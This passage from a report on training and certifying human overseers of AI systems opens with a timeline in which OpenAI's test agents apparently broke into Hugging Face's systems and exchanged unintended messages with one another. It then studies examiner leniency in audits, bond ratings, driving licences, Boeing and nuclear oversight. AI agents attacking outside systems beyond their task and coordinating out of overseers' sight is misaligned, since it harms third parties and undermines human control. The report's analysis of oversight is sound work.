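| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test of the agents, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take an affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the break-in begins |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
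| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain the agents |

OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after it began on 8 July and six days after the attack ended. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected the company. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realised that its own agents were responsible.

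People had the means to intervene. The on-call team could have advised stopping the test on 27 June, and staff shut down a whole service on 5 July. But they lacked a clear picture of what the agents were doing. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents in a way nobody intended. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still had not recognized the significance of this. As with the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island, what one group knew did not reach the people who needed it. Training can help with this if people from different teams take part in the same exercises.

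Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents during the attack. The attack lasted about four days, so the agents averaged roughly one action every 20 seconds. At 15 seconds per action, a person would need 73 hours to read them all. A small team could do that, but it would first have to pick those actions out from everything else OpenAI's agents were doing. Most of the actions failed, so an overseer who looked at only a few might well have seen no reason for alarm. Hugging Face also noted that such agents increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret.

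Staff could learn to decide when an alert justifies a pause, since teaching them to read faster would achieve little in these conditions. The decision depends on how much more harm a missed incident would do than a needless pause. If it would do 100 times as much, staff should pause whenever the chance that an alert marks the start of an incident is above about 1 per cent. The ratio is invented, but pausing a test probably does much less harm than a break-in at another company. Trainers could present staff with old alerts from both harmless tests and real incidents, including the alert of 27 June, and count both the incidents they miss and the harmless tests they stop.

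Such training only helps once there is an alert. Since the incident, OpenAI has improved its monitoring of what its agents do and the reasoning they write as they work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When agents act faster than people can respond, software could also pause them automatically and let people decide whether they may continue. Staff would then have time to think, but their position would be much like that of the remote assistant in Austin, who mistakenly let a car continue after it had stopped itself. They would need practice in refusing to restart a system, perhaps while colleagues wait for the results.

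### What case reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The Army's board of inquiry found enough evidence to have aborted the missile that hit the F-18, and recommended reprimanding the officer who had not done so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge the on-call team's advice of 27 June fairly, one would have to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

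People looking back on an accident tend to blame whoever had the last chance to intervene. They can more easily imagine the operator in Tempe looking up two seconds earlier than Uber making a different decision the previous autumn about how many people to put in each car, even though that decision affected every trip. A deployer may also find it cheaper to retrain one person than to redesign a system. Ben Green's warning that overseers end up taking the blame for faulty algorithms applies here, although the Kemeny Commission shows that investigators can avoid putting all the blame on operators.

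Accident reports are also a poor guide to whether training works, because investigators rarely see the cases where an overseer prevented an accident. Suppose that nine in ten overseers have taken a course, and that trained overseers miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults while untrained ones miss 30 per cent. Out of every 1,000 dangerous faults, trained overseers would face 900 and miss 90, while untrained ones would face 100 and miss 30. Three-quarters of the accidents would involve someone who had taken the course, even though it cut the rate of misses by two-thirds. An investigator who read only the accident files could easily conclude that the course was useless.

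Interviews can recover some of the cases that accident investigations miss. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 people who drive Teslas with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, systems that steer and brake but need constant supervision. Drivers described taking over because the system steered erratically or started to run a red light, and one of the most common reasons was that they expected it to fail. None of them had to pass an examination in supervising the car, so people can evidently do some of this work without one. However, Nordhoff recruited them from Tesla forums and social media, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Drivers who take over early also cannot know whether the system would have failed.

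Deployers of AI systems can judge overseers' training better than accident investigators can, because they can record successful interventions as well as failures. Waymo, for instance, could check how often its remote assistants answered the same question about other school buses, and how often they were right. If they were nearly always right, the mistake in Austin would be weak evidence of a problem with their training. If new assistants were wrong much more often than experienced ones, or if everyone's answers got worse towards the end of a shift, the company could judge much better whether to change the course or the working hours.

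## Experiments and statistics on who pays the certifier

A certifier that needs business from whoever pays it has a reason to pass people it should fail. No one seems to have measured how often this happens with AI overseers. Economists have measured it for pollution auditors, driving examiners, bond-rating agencies, vehicle testers and factory auditors, in two cases by having someone independent repeat the examiner's work.

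### Why an examiner might be lenient

In many inspection markets, the examined party chooses the examiner and pays the fee. It usually wants a favourable result, and it can go elsewhere next year if it does not get one. Examiners who want repeat business therefore gain from a reputation for leniency, and they risk little if a lenient result looks just like an honest one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that examiners who already know which result they will report can also skip the measurements and undercut honest competitors.

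In money terms, leniency pays when

business gained by leniency > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a false pass brings an examiner €1,000 in future fees (the numbers are invented). If the chance of being caught is 1 in 100, the examiner must stand to lose more than €100,000 before honesty pays better. If the chance is 1 in 5, a loss of just over €5,000 is enough. Many examiners are honest regardless of this calculation, but dishonest ones may take their customers.

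A regulator can change who pays the examiner, who chooses the examiner, and how many examiners compete for the same customers. Each of these affects how much business an examiner gains by being lenient. The regulator can also have someone re-check a sample of results, which makes a lenient examiner more likely to be caught.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The regulator certified the audit teams and reassessed them every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these safeguards, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use.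 Factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. For a random half of the factories, a lottery chose the auditor and a central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect a check.

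Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of chimneys exceeded the legal limit for dust, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure is least likely to attract attention. The table gives the share of dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
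|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result. At least some of these auditors could report accurately when they had an incentive to. This counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

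Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The difference in average pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

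Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, probably because only they expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate examinations of AI overseers would similarly do little good if people who failed went on overseeing the system.

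The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. A factory could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would be a weak deterrent if factories still chose their auditors and preferred lenient ones. Assigning auditors by lottery would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

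There is some evidence about the effects of the individual parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules. This comparison was not randomised, so it depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed. Audit firms also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if the engineers had recently re-checked one of their readings there, perhaps because the firms realised it could happen again.

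### When only the payer changes

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The agency Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the bonds' issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

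While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to Moody's level. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Duflo and colleagues mention a later comparison by Strobl and Xia that supports the same conclusion. The ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

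S&P's ratings rose after issuers replaced investors as the payer, a result that suited the issuers. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, and S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. Besides making issuers pay, the switch may have given them more influence over who rated them, because a paying issuer can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

Having investors pay for credit ratings instead of bond issuers can introduce a different bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Some investors want such bonds but must hold more capital against them when the rating is low, so they too benefit from a generous rating and may not want an accurate one. Changing who pays improves a certifier's independence only if the new payer wants an accurate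 answer.

Big brands often require their suppliers' factories to pass an audit against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

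Nobody repeated these audits, so the number of violations reported is an uncertain measure of their accuracy. Suppliers who pay for their own audits might run better factories, and suppliers that a team has visited before may have fixed the problems it found. Trained auditors may also report more trivial or mistaken violations, much as a suspicious overseer raises more false alarms. But the findings on payment agree with those on bonds. The finding on training suggests that some audits are lenient because the auditors don't notice problems, and changing who pays wouldn't fix that.

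### Competition for customers

Competition usually makes a service cheaper or better, but customers may prefer a worse inspection. For example, a driver whose car needs an emissions test gains little from an accurate result, since other people breathe most of the exhaust.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is worse when rules restrict price competition, because a facility that can't offer a lower price can still offer an easier pass. Nobody assigned competitors at random, so places with many testers might differ in other ways. However, the departure of failed customers is what one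 would expect if customers were shopping for a pass.

The results of emissions tests also show signs of manipulation. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of results drops abruptly at the legal limit, much as it does in the Gujarat auditors' reports. When the state tightened the limit, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

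Having fewer examiners might therefore make them stricter, partly because a body with a large market share has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in principle, but think recent American history shows that concentration is not enough, because even very concentrated markets failed to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. A sole examiner also has less reason to keep fees low or improve the test.

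Competition among certifiers corrupts a test only when the party being tested can choose the certifier. Many audit firms took part in the new system in Gujarat, but they could not win a particular factory's business by promising it a good report. Certifying bodies could similarly compete for a regulator's contract, for example on price and quality, without competing for candidates.

### Driving licences in Delhi

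The closest experiment on certifying individuals concerns driving licences in New Delhi, where three of the conditions a reformer might want were already in place. The examiners were public officials, and their department charged a fixed official fee. Applicants had to use the office for their own district, so the offices did not compete for them.

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 men who wanted a driving licence. They randomly offered some of the men 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay, for getting the licence almost as quickly as the law allowed, offered others free driving lessons, and used the rest as a comparison group. Those who got a licence then took a surprise test at a driving school, where the examiner did not know which group they were in.

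In the comparison group, 37 per cent obtained a licence, and 61 per cent of these failed the surprise test. Those who failed could not answer basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, so the examiner would not take them onto the road. Men offered the bonus were about 28 percentage points more likely to obtain a licence, and 69 per cent of those licensed failed the test. The difference between the two failure rates could easily be due to chance. But because so many more men in the bonus group obtained a licence, about 45 in every 100 men in that group both obtained one and failed the test, compared with 23 in the comparison group.

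Only 11 per cent of the licence holders in the lesson group failed, so the lessons worked. In the 2006 results, they did little to help people get a licence, but *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the published version, reports in its abstract that the lesson group was also more likely to get one. In both versions, a bonus for getting a licence quickly led people to obtain one without learning to drive.

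They mostly did this through agents, who deal with the licensing office privately for a fee. Only 12 per cent of those who hired an agent took the official driving test, compared with nearly everyone who didn't hire one. Officials failed about 35 per cent of the people who began by taking the test, regardless of whether they could drive. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that officials did this to push applicants towards agents, who shared the money with them. The official price was still 450 rupees for everyone, but comparison-group members who got a licence paid 1,127 on average, as applicants had found a private way to pay for the result.

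The researchers also sent trained actors to ask agents for help. Agents quoted the same price to actors who said they could not drive and had no time to learn as they did to everyone else. Agents were much more likely to turn away actors without proof of age or address, and charged more when they did help them. Bertrand and colleagues suggest the reason is that an official's superiors can check a document later, but not whether someone could drive on the day of the test. If an AI certifying body kept only a list of passes, its superiors would likewise be unable to check whether the people on it were competent when tested.

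### Which lever has the best support

Delhi is a useful contrast to Gujarat because its offices had no competitors and applicants could not choose between them, yet the results were very poor. But the two places differ in many other ways, including how much corruption people expect, and the last column of the table measures different things.

| | Official source of the examiner's pay | Who chooses the examiner | Competition for customers? | Re-checks | Wrong results |
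|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Yes | Very few | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new rules | Central fund | Lottery | No | One reading in five | About 5% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Delhi licences | State | Set by home address | No | None of driving skill | 61% of licence holders in the comparison group failed a surprise test |

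Re-checking probably has the best support of the four levers, although no randomised trial has tested it on its own. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate after a re-check and when their pay depended on re-checks. In Delhi, officials and agents seem to have been more willing to bend the one rule that nobody could check afterwards than the rules that somebody could check. Re-checks also show whether the other three levers are working. Without the engineers' readings, the old audits in Gujarat would have suggested that the factories were fairly clean.

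The evidence that payment matters comes from more markets, but it mostly shows that examiners favour whoever pays them, and a new payer may have its own reasons to want a wrong answer. The evidence on competition comes from one very large study. Removing the choice of examiner has the least separate evidence, because in Gujarat it was introduced together with all the other changes. Relying on re-checks alone would still be rash, because they deter only examiners who expect to lose something if a re-check goes badly, and, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, the people doing the re-checks can also be corrupted.

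Re-checks can also expose a lenient certifying body even when each result is too uncertain to judge one person. Suppose that an independent examiner retests 40 overseers whom a body has passed, and that 10 per cent fail if the body is honest, perhaps through bad luck, and 30 per cent fail if it is lenient. If nine or more failures triggered an investigation, a lenient body would be investigated about 89 times in 100 and an honest one less than twice in 100. The failure rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that one overseer's result does not affect another's.

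### Who wants an AI overseer to pass

In Gujarat, the factory being audited paid for the audit. With AI overseers, the deployer or developer may pay for the examination, but the candidate also has a stake in the result because they could lose the job if they fail. A central fund would remove the deployer's influence over the fee but not the candidate's reasons to cheat or offer a bribe. The Delhi results are a warning about this, although an official who tests strangers for a low wage is probably easier to bribe than an examiner who marks recorded decisions in a simulator.

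Deployers differ in what they want from a test. A company choosing whom to trust with its customers' money wants the test to separate good overseers from bad ones. A company that has already hired 50 overseers and needs to show a regulator that they are competent mainly wants them to pass, and may want this even more if other people bear most of the losses when an overseer misses a fault. In that case the deployer and the candidate both want a pass, and the public, which would benefit from a fail, has no part in the examination.

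A developer has another reason to want high pass rates, because many failures would suggest that its system is hard to oversee. A few large developers could also provide most of a certifying body's income. S&P's ratings rose where it could expect the highest fees, so the size of the client probably matters as well as who pays. If so, a body that certifies overseers for dozens of small deployers may be safer than one that depends on a single developer, even if the candidates' employers pay in both cases.

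Examiners could hide leniency more easily than auditors could in Gujarat. Engineers can measure the dust in a chimney again ten days later and expect a roughly similar figure. An overseer's hit rate is uncertain even after a long examination, so if a candidate who passed does badly on a retest, the examiner can blame bad luck. But software can record every decision a candidate makes in the simulator, and a second examiner can mark the same performance without seeing the first result. That check wasn't possible in Delhi, where most of the licence holders had never taken a driving test.

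The studies from all these markets mainly cover examiners who gain money or business from a favourable result. They provide much less evidence about examiners who used to work for the company concerned, hope to work there later, or are still on its staff, as in parts of aviation and nuclear power. Paying such people from a central fund would not remove their ties to their colleagues.

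## Case histories of certifiers funded or staffed by industry

Besides paying examiners, companies sometimes lend staff to the regulator, found their own accreditation body or help to write the standard. There seem to be no experiments on these arrangements, so the evidence comes from case histories. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX received far too little training, while the US nuclear industry's own institute seems to have been fairly strict. A scheme for people who control ships from shore is too new to judge.

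### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a modernised version of an airliner that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which changed how it handled near a stall, and added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high, MCAS pushed it down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Neither crew could regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

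The FAA's own staff decide how much extra training pilots need for a new variant, on a scale from A to E. Boeing wanted level B, which means computer lessons without a simulator, for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that this mattered so much to Boeing because simulators were scarce. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

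In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old aircraft and the new one. The Committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract, although the figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy.

Boeing therefore treated level B as a design goal. In 2014, two years before the FAA decided, it announced in a press release that pilots of the previous model would need no simulator course. It also left out a system that estimates airspeed independently of the usual sensors, partly because adding it might have led to more training.

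MCAS also threatened the goal. In 2013, after a meeting about the system, a Boeing employee wrote that if the company emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". A colleague authorised to act for the FAA agreed not to emphasise it, according to the House report, as quoted by AirInsight. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency has too few engineers to do it all. Boeing pays these representatives, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as the FAA's own engineers would.

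Four of the representatives knew about a simulator test in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". The House Committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it noted the test result in six internal reports, according to CBS News. Boeing maintained that federal regulations did not require it to share the result.

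The FAA staff responsible for pilot training objected to level B. In May 2015 they listed six new systems on the MAX that might require more training, including three likely to require simulator training. MCAS was not on the list, because Boeing had described it as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power and extended it to lower speeds. A few hours after managers approved this change, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether he knew about the change, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

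The FAA approved level B training in August 2016, after test flights to look for differences between the two aircraft, and estimated that pilots could finish the lessons in about two hours. MCAS was meant to act only near a stall, so ordinary flights would probably not have shown what it could do when a sensor failed.

A month later, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the level B training. When foreign airlines considered simulator sessions anyway, the chief technical pilot talked at least one out of it. In June 2017, 16 months before a Lion Air MAX crashed, he complained to a colleague that the airline might need a simulator to fly the plane.

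Two former managers of the MAX programme told the Committee that they had wanted the two aircraft to feel alike for safety, since a pilot might fly both on the same day. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Boeing discouraged airlines from offering more than the minimum training.

Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes. Training required because of the 2015 objections would have covered the systems on that list, and pilots could have spent hours in a simulator without meeting an MCAS failure. A written explanation might not have been enough either. Eight days after the first crash, Boeing warned pilots that a faulty sensor could push the nose down, but the second crash still happened four months later. Pilots probably needed to practise handling the failure itself, as the Berlin students did with theirs. Nobody at the FAA could have required that without knowing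 how dangerous the failure was. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### What the inspector general found and Congress changed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than a violation would have been, because another manufacturer could follow the same process with the same result. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent.

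Boeing influenced the FAA staff who chose level B mainly through what it told them and what it left out. It neither employed nor paid them, so paying examiners from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would not have solved this problem.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with those employees' work. The disclosure rule addresses the MCAS problem most directly, but it relies on the manufacturer to describe the system honestly.

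Later evaluations suggest partial progress. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which left fewer opportunities to retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so through pay and furlough decisions. By June 2026 the FAA had not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations. One is that the group that sets pilot training should document its approvals and test flights properly and follow consistent procedures across its offices.

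Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. While the FAA was testing the repaired aircraft, the company "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. This is a good reason for a certifying body to keep developers away from candidates before a test, though it is not evidence that the reforms failed, because it happened before the Act took effect.

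### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it through membership fees and lend it experienced employees, who help its own staff evaluate other members' plants. INPO gives each plant a grade. A separate board, which includes people from outside the industry, decides whether to accredit the plants' training programmes and can put a weak one on probation.

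The NRC accepts this accreditation as evidence that a training programme meets its rules. For some years it relied on INPO's programme in place of binding rules, until a court decided in 1990 that this did not satisfy the law. Throughout, the NRC has kept its powers to license reactor operators individually, inspect plants and order them to close. Even if INPO judges a training programme leniently, the NRC still decides who gets a licence, and a high failure rate on the NRC's examinations would show a problem with the programme.

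Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success, even though it lives on fees from the companies it inspects and so has a reason to be lenient. He explains its strictness partly by the owners' shared exposure to accidents, since a serious accident at one plant might turn the public and the regulator against all of them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) quotes a common industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere" and notes that investment in nuclear power falls after accidents. US law also ties the owners together financially. When the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all large US reactors have to contribute.

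Rees also points to peer pressure. Chief executives learned at INPO's annual meetings how their plants' grades compared with others', which embarrassed those near the bottom. A poor grade could also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Since the evaluators included people who did the same job elsewhere, a plant manager could not easily dismiss their criticism as ignorant.

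INPO's peer pressure worked much better when the NRC backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Without the NRC's order, the executives might have kept ignoring INPO.

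It is hard to tell how much INPO improved safety. US reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start, but the NRC became stricter in the same period, and there was no group of plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught.

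Critics object most of all to INPO's secrecy. INPO shares its evaluations with the plants and lets the NRC see them, but does not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, sued for access to INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep them confidential. INPO's supporters argue that people admit mistakes more readily when their admissions stay confidential. This is plausible, and secrecy probably helps INPO find problems. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing INPO's grades with each plant's later record, which would be the best test of whether INPO is as strict as Rees believes.

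### DNV's scheme for remote ship operators

DNV wrote its competence standard for operators of remote control centres with four partners, which it named in its announcement of the scheme, *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*. Two of them were companies with an interest in the result. Kongsberg Maritime makes control systems for ships, including autonomous ones, and Wilhelmsen is a shipping company. The other two were the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates Norwegian ships. DNV did not say in the announcement who paid for the work.

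DNV had a good reason to involve the developer. It published the standard in 2021, when unmanned ships were only about to enter service, so hardly anyone had done the job long enough to support a proper job analysis. Kongsberg's engineers knew what the operator would see on the screen, what the system could handle alone and how it was likely to fail, and Wilhelmsen knew how ships are run. The standard covers emergencies, communication with other parties on the ship's behalf, and how people work with the machine, and an outsider would have had to guess at much of this.

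Kongsberg and Wilhelmsen also had a clear conflict of interest. They had founded a joint company, Massterly, in 2018 to run autonomous ships from shore, so they stood to both sell the technology and employ the operators. A demanding standard would raise the cost of training their own operators but could also keep out smaller competitors, so they had reasons to favor either a modest standard or a strict one. Nothing published shows that either company pushed for one or the other. One could look for bias by comparing successive drafts with each partner's comments, or by having people without a stake in the technology repeat the job analysis now that such ships are in service.

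DNV's *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons* describes a standard for independent test centres that have no links to training organisations or shipowners. A centre's certificate lasts five years, and the centre has to pass an audit every year. The description does not mention links to equipment makers, so unless the full standard rules out such links, a developer might be able to run the examination on its own system.

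DNV also has a commercial interest in certification. It offers to certify the training centres, their simulators and courses, the examination centres and the bodies that issue certificates, so it could earn fees at almost every step. It also certifies ships' equipment, so companies such as Kongsberg may be its customers for that work. Someone other than DNV should therefore check how well certified operators perform. These interests do not show that DNV is lenient, however, and leniency could damage the reputation for careful inspection on which its business depends.

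### When industry involvement went with strictness

| | Boeing 737 MAX | INPO | DNV's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Boeing paid the representatives, and the FAA paid the staff who set the training | Plant owners | Not stated for the drafting |
| Who supplied the expertise | Mainly Boeing | INPO's staff and employees of other plants | DNV, a developer, a shipping company, a university and a regulator |
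| What the regulator kept | The final decisions on the aircraft and the training | Operators' licences, inspections and the power to close plants | The choice of whether to recognise the certificate |
| What happened | About two hours of lessons that left out MCAS | Apparently strict, but the evaluations are secret | No evidence yet of strictness or leniency |

Incentives explain the difference between Boeing and INPO better than industry funding does. INPO got all its income from the industry, while taxpayers funded the FAA staff who set the MAX training. Plant owners employ the operators and can lose a reactor worth billions when training fails, as the owners of Three Mile Island did. Boeing sold aircraft that other companies' pilots would fly, and every extra hour of training made the aircraft harder to sell. In AI terms, INPO's members are deployers and Boeing is a developer.

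The regulators also differed in what they knew. The FAA could require simulator training or refuse certification, but Boeing controlled most of what the agency knew about MCAS. INPO's evaluators could walk around a plant, watch a crew in its simulator and recognise a poor answer from their own experience. The NRC also examined operators itself, so it did not have to rely on what INPO or the plant's owner told it.

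The oil, chemical and software industries could not simply copy INPO's structure. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run the new body, because the API also lobbies for the industry. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the API.

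### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

AI developers share some exposure to each other's accidents. A serious one could lead to stricter laws for all of them, or make customers wary of AI agents in general. But customers could also just move to a rival. In the 1980s most US plant owners were local monopolies, so they had little business to gain when another company's reactor failed. For an AI developer, a strict common standard pays off through fewer accidents at a rival when

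fall in the chance of a rival's accident × (own loss from that accident − business gained from the rival) > own cost of the standard

Suppose a strict standard for overseers cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at a developer's rival from 5 to 3 per cent (the numbers are invented). If such an accident would cost the developer €1 billion in lost trust and new restrictions but bring it €400 million of the rival's business, the standard is worth 0.02 × €600 million, or €12 million a year, to the developer. If the accident would instead bring in €1.2 billion, the developer would gain from it, so preventing accidents at the rival would give the developer no reason to support the standard, however little it cost. The developer would still want to prevent its own accidents, but it can train its overseers to do that without a common standard.

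Competition also makes training more expensive for a developer than it was for a plant owner. Owners could usually recover the cost through electricity prices that a public commission approved. A developer whose agent requires a week of overseer training may lose customers to one whose agent supposedly requires an hour. A fixed minimum for each type of system would ease this pressure. But a certifying body must also decide whether each new version needs extra training, which gives the developer much the same incentive Boeing had with level B. A sales contract that promises customers no retraining would be a clear warning sign.

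Peer inspection would be possible but awkward. A developer would have to show competitors' staff how its agents fail and how often overseers miss the failures, which could reveal a lot about products still in development. INPO relied on confidentiality, but plant owners had few commercial secrets to keep from one another. Developers might agree to share staged failures and overseers' results without sharing details of the models. That would be enough to compare how often overseers catch failures, but perhaps not to understand why one system is harder to oversee than another.

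AI developers also lack a regulator like the NRC. No public authority examines AI overseers, and the EU's requirement that deployers appoint competent ones will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The threat of fines under that law may eventually give a self-regulatory body some backing, but a regulator that knows only what the developer tells it would be in the FAA's position. To avoid that, the regulator would need to run the current version of a system itself, with overseers the developer had not coached, and see which failures they miss.

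AI developers meet few of the conditions that seem to have kept INPO strict. Deployers in one line of work might meet more of them. Hospitals that use similar AI systems, for example, employ the overseers, answer for harm to their patients and compete less fiercely than developers do. They could fund a common body and lend it experienced staff to evaluate one another's overseers, while developers supply information about faults but have no vote on the standard. But the hospitals would have less reason to be strict with each other than reactor owners do, because harm to a patient at one hospital does not cost all the others money the way a nuclear accident would cost every reactor owner.

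## Certificates for AI overseers today and ways to keep certifiers independent

Hospitals that want a common examination for their AI overseers cannot simply buy one. Several companies sell certificates for people who manage or build AI agents, but the examinations mostly test knowledge, and the issuers do not list stopping a failing system among the tasks candidates must perform. An international standard covers how certifying bodies should stay impartial, but it does not specify who should pay for them or where their staff should come from.

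### Certificates on sale

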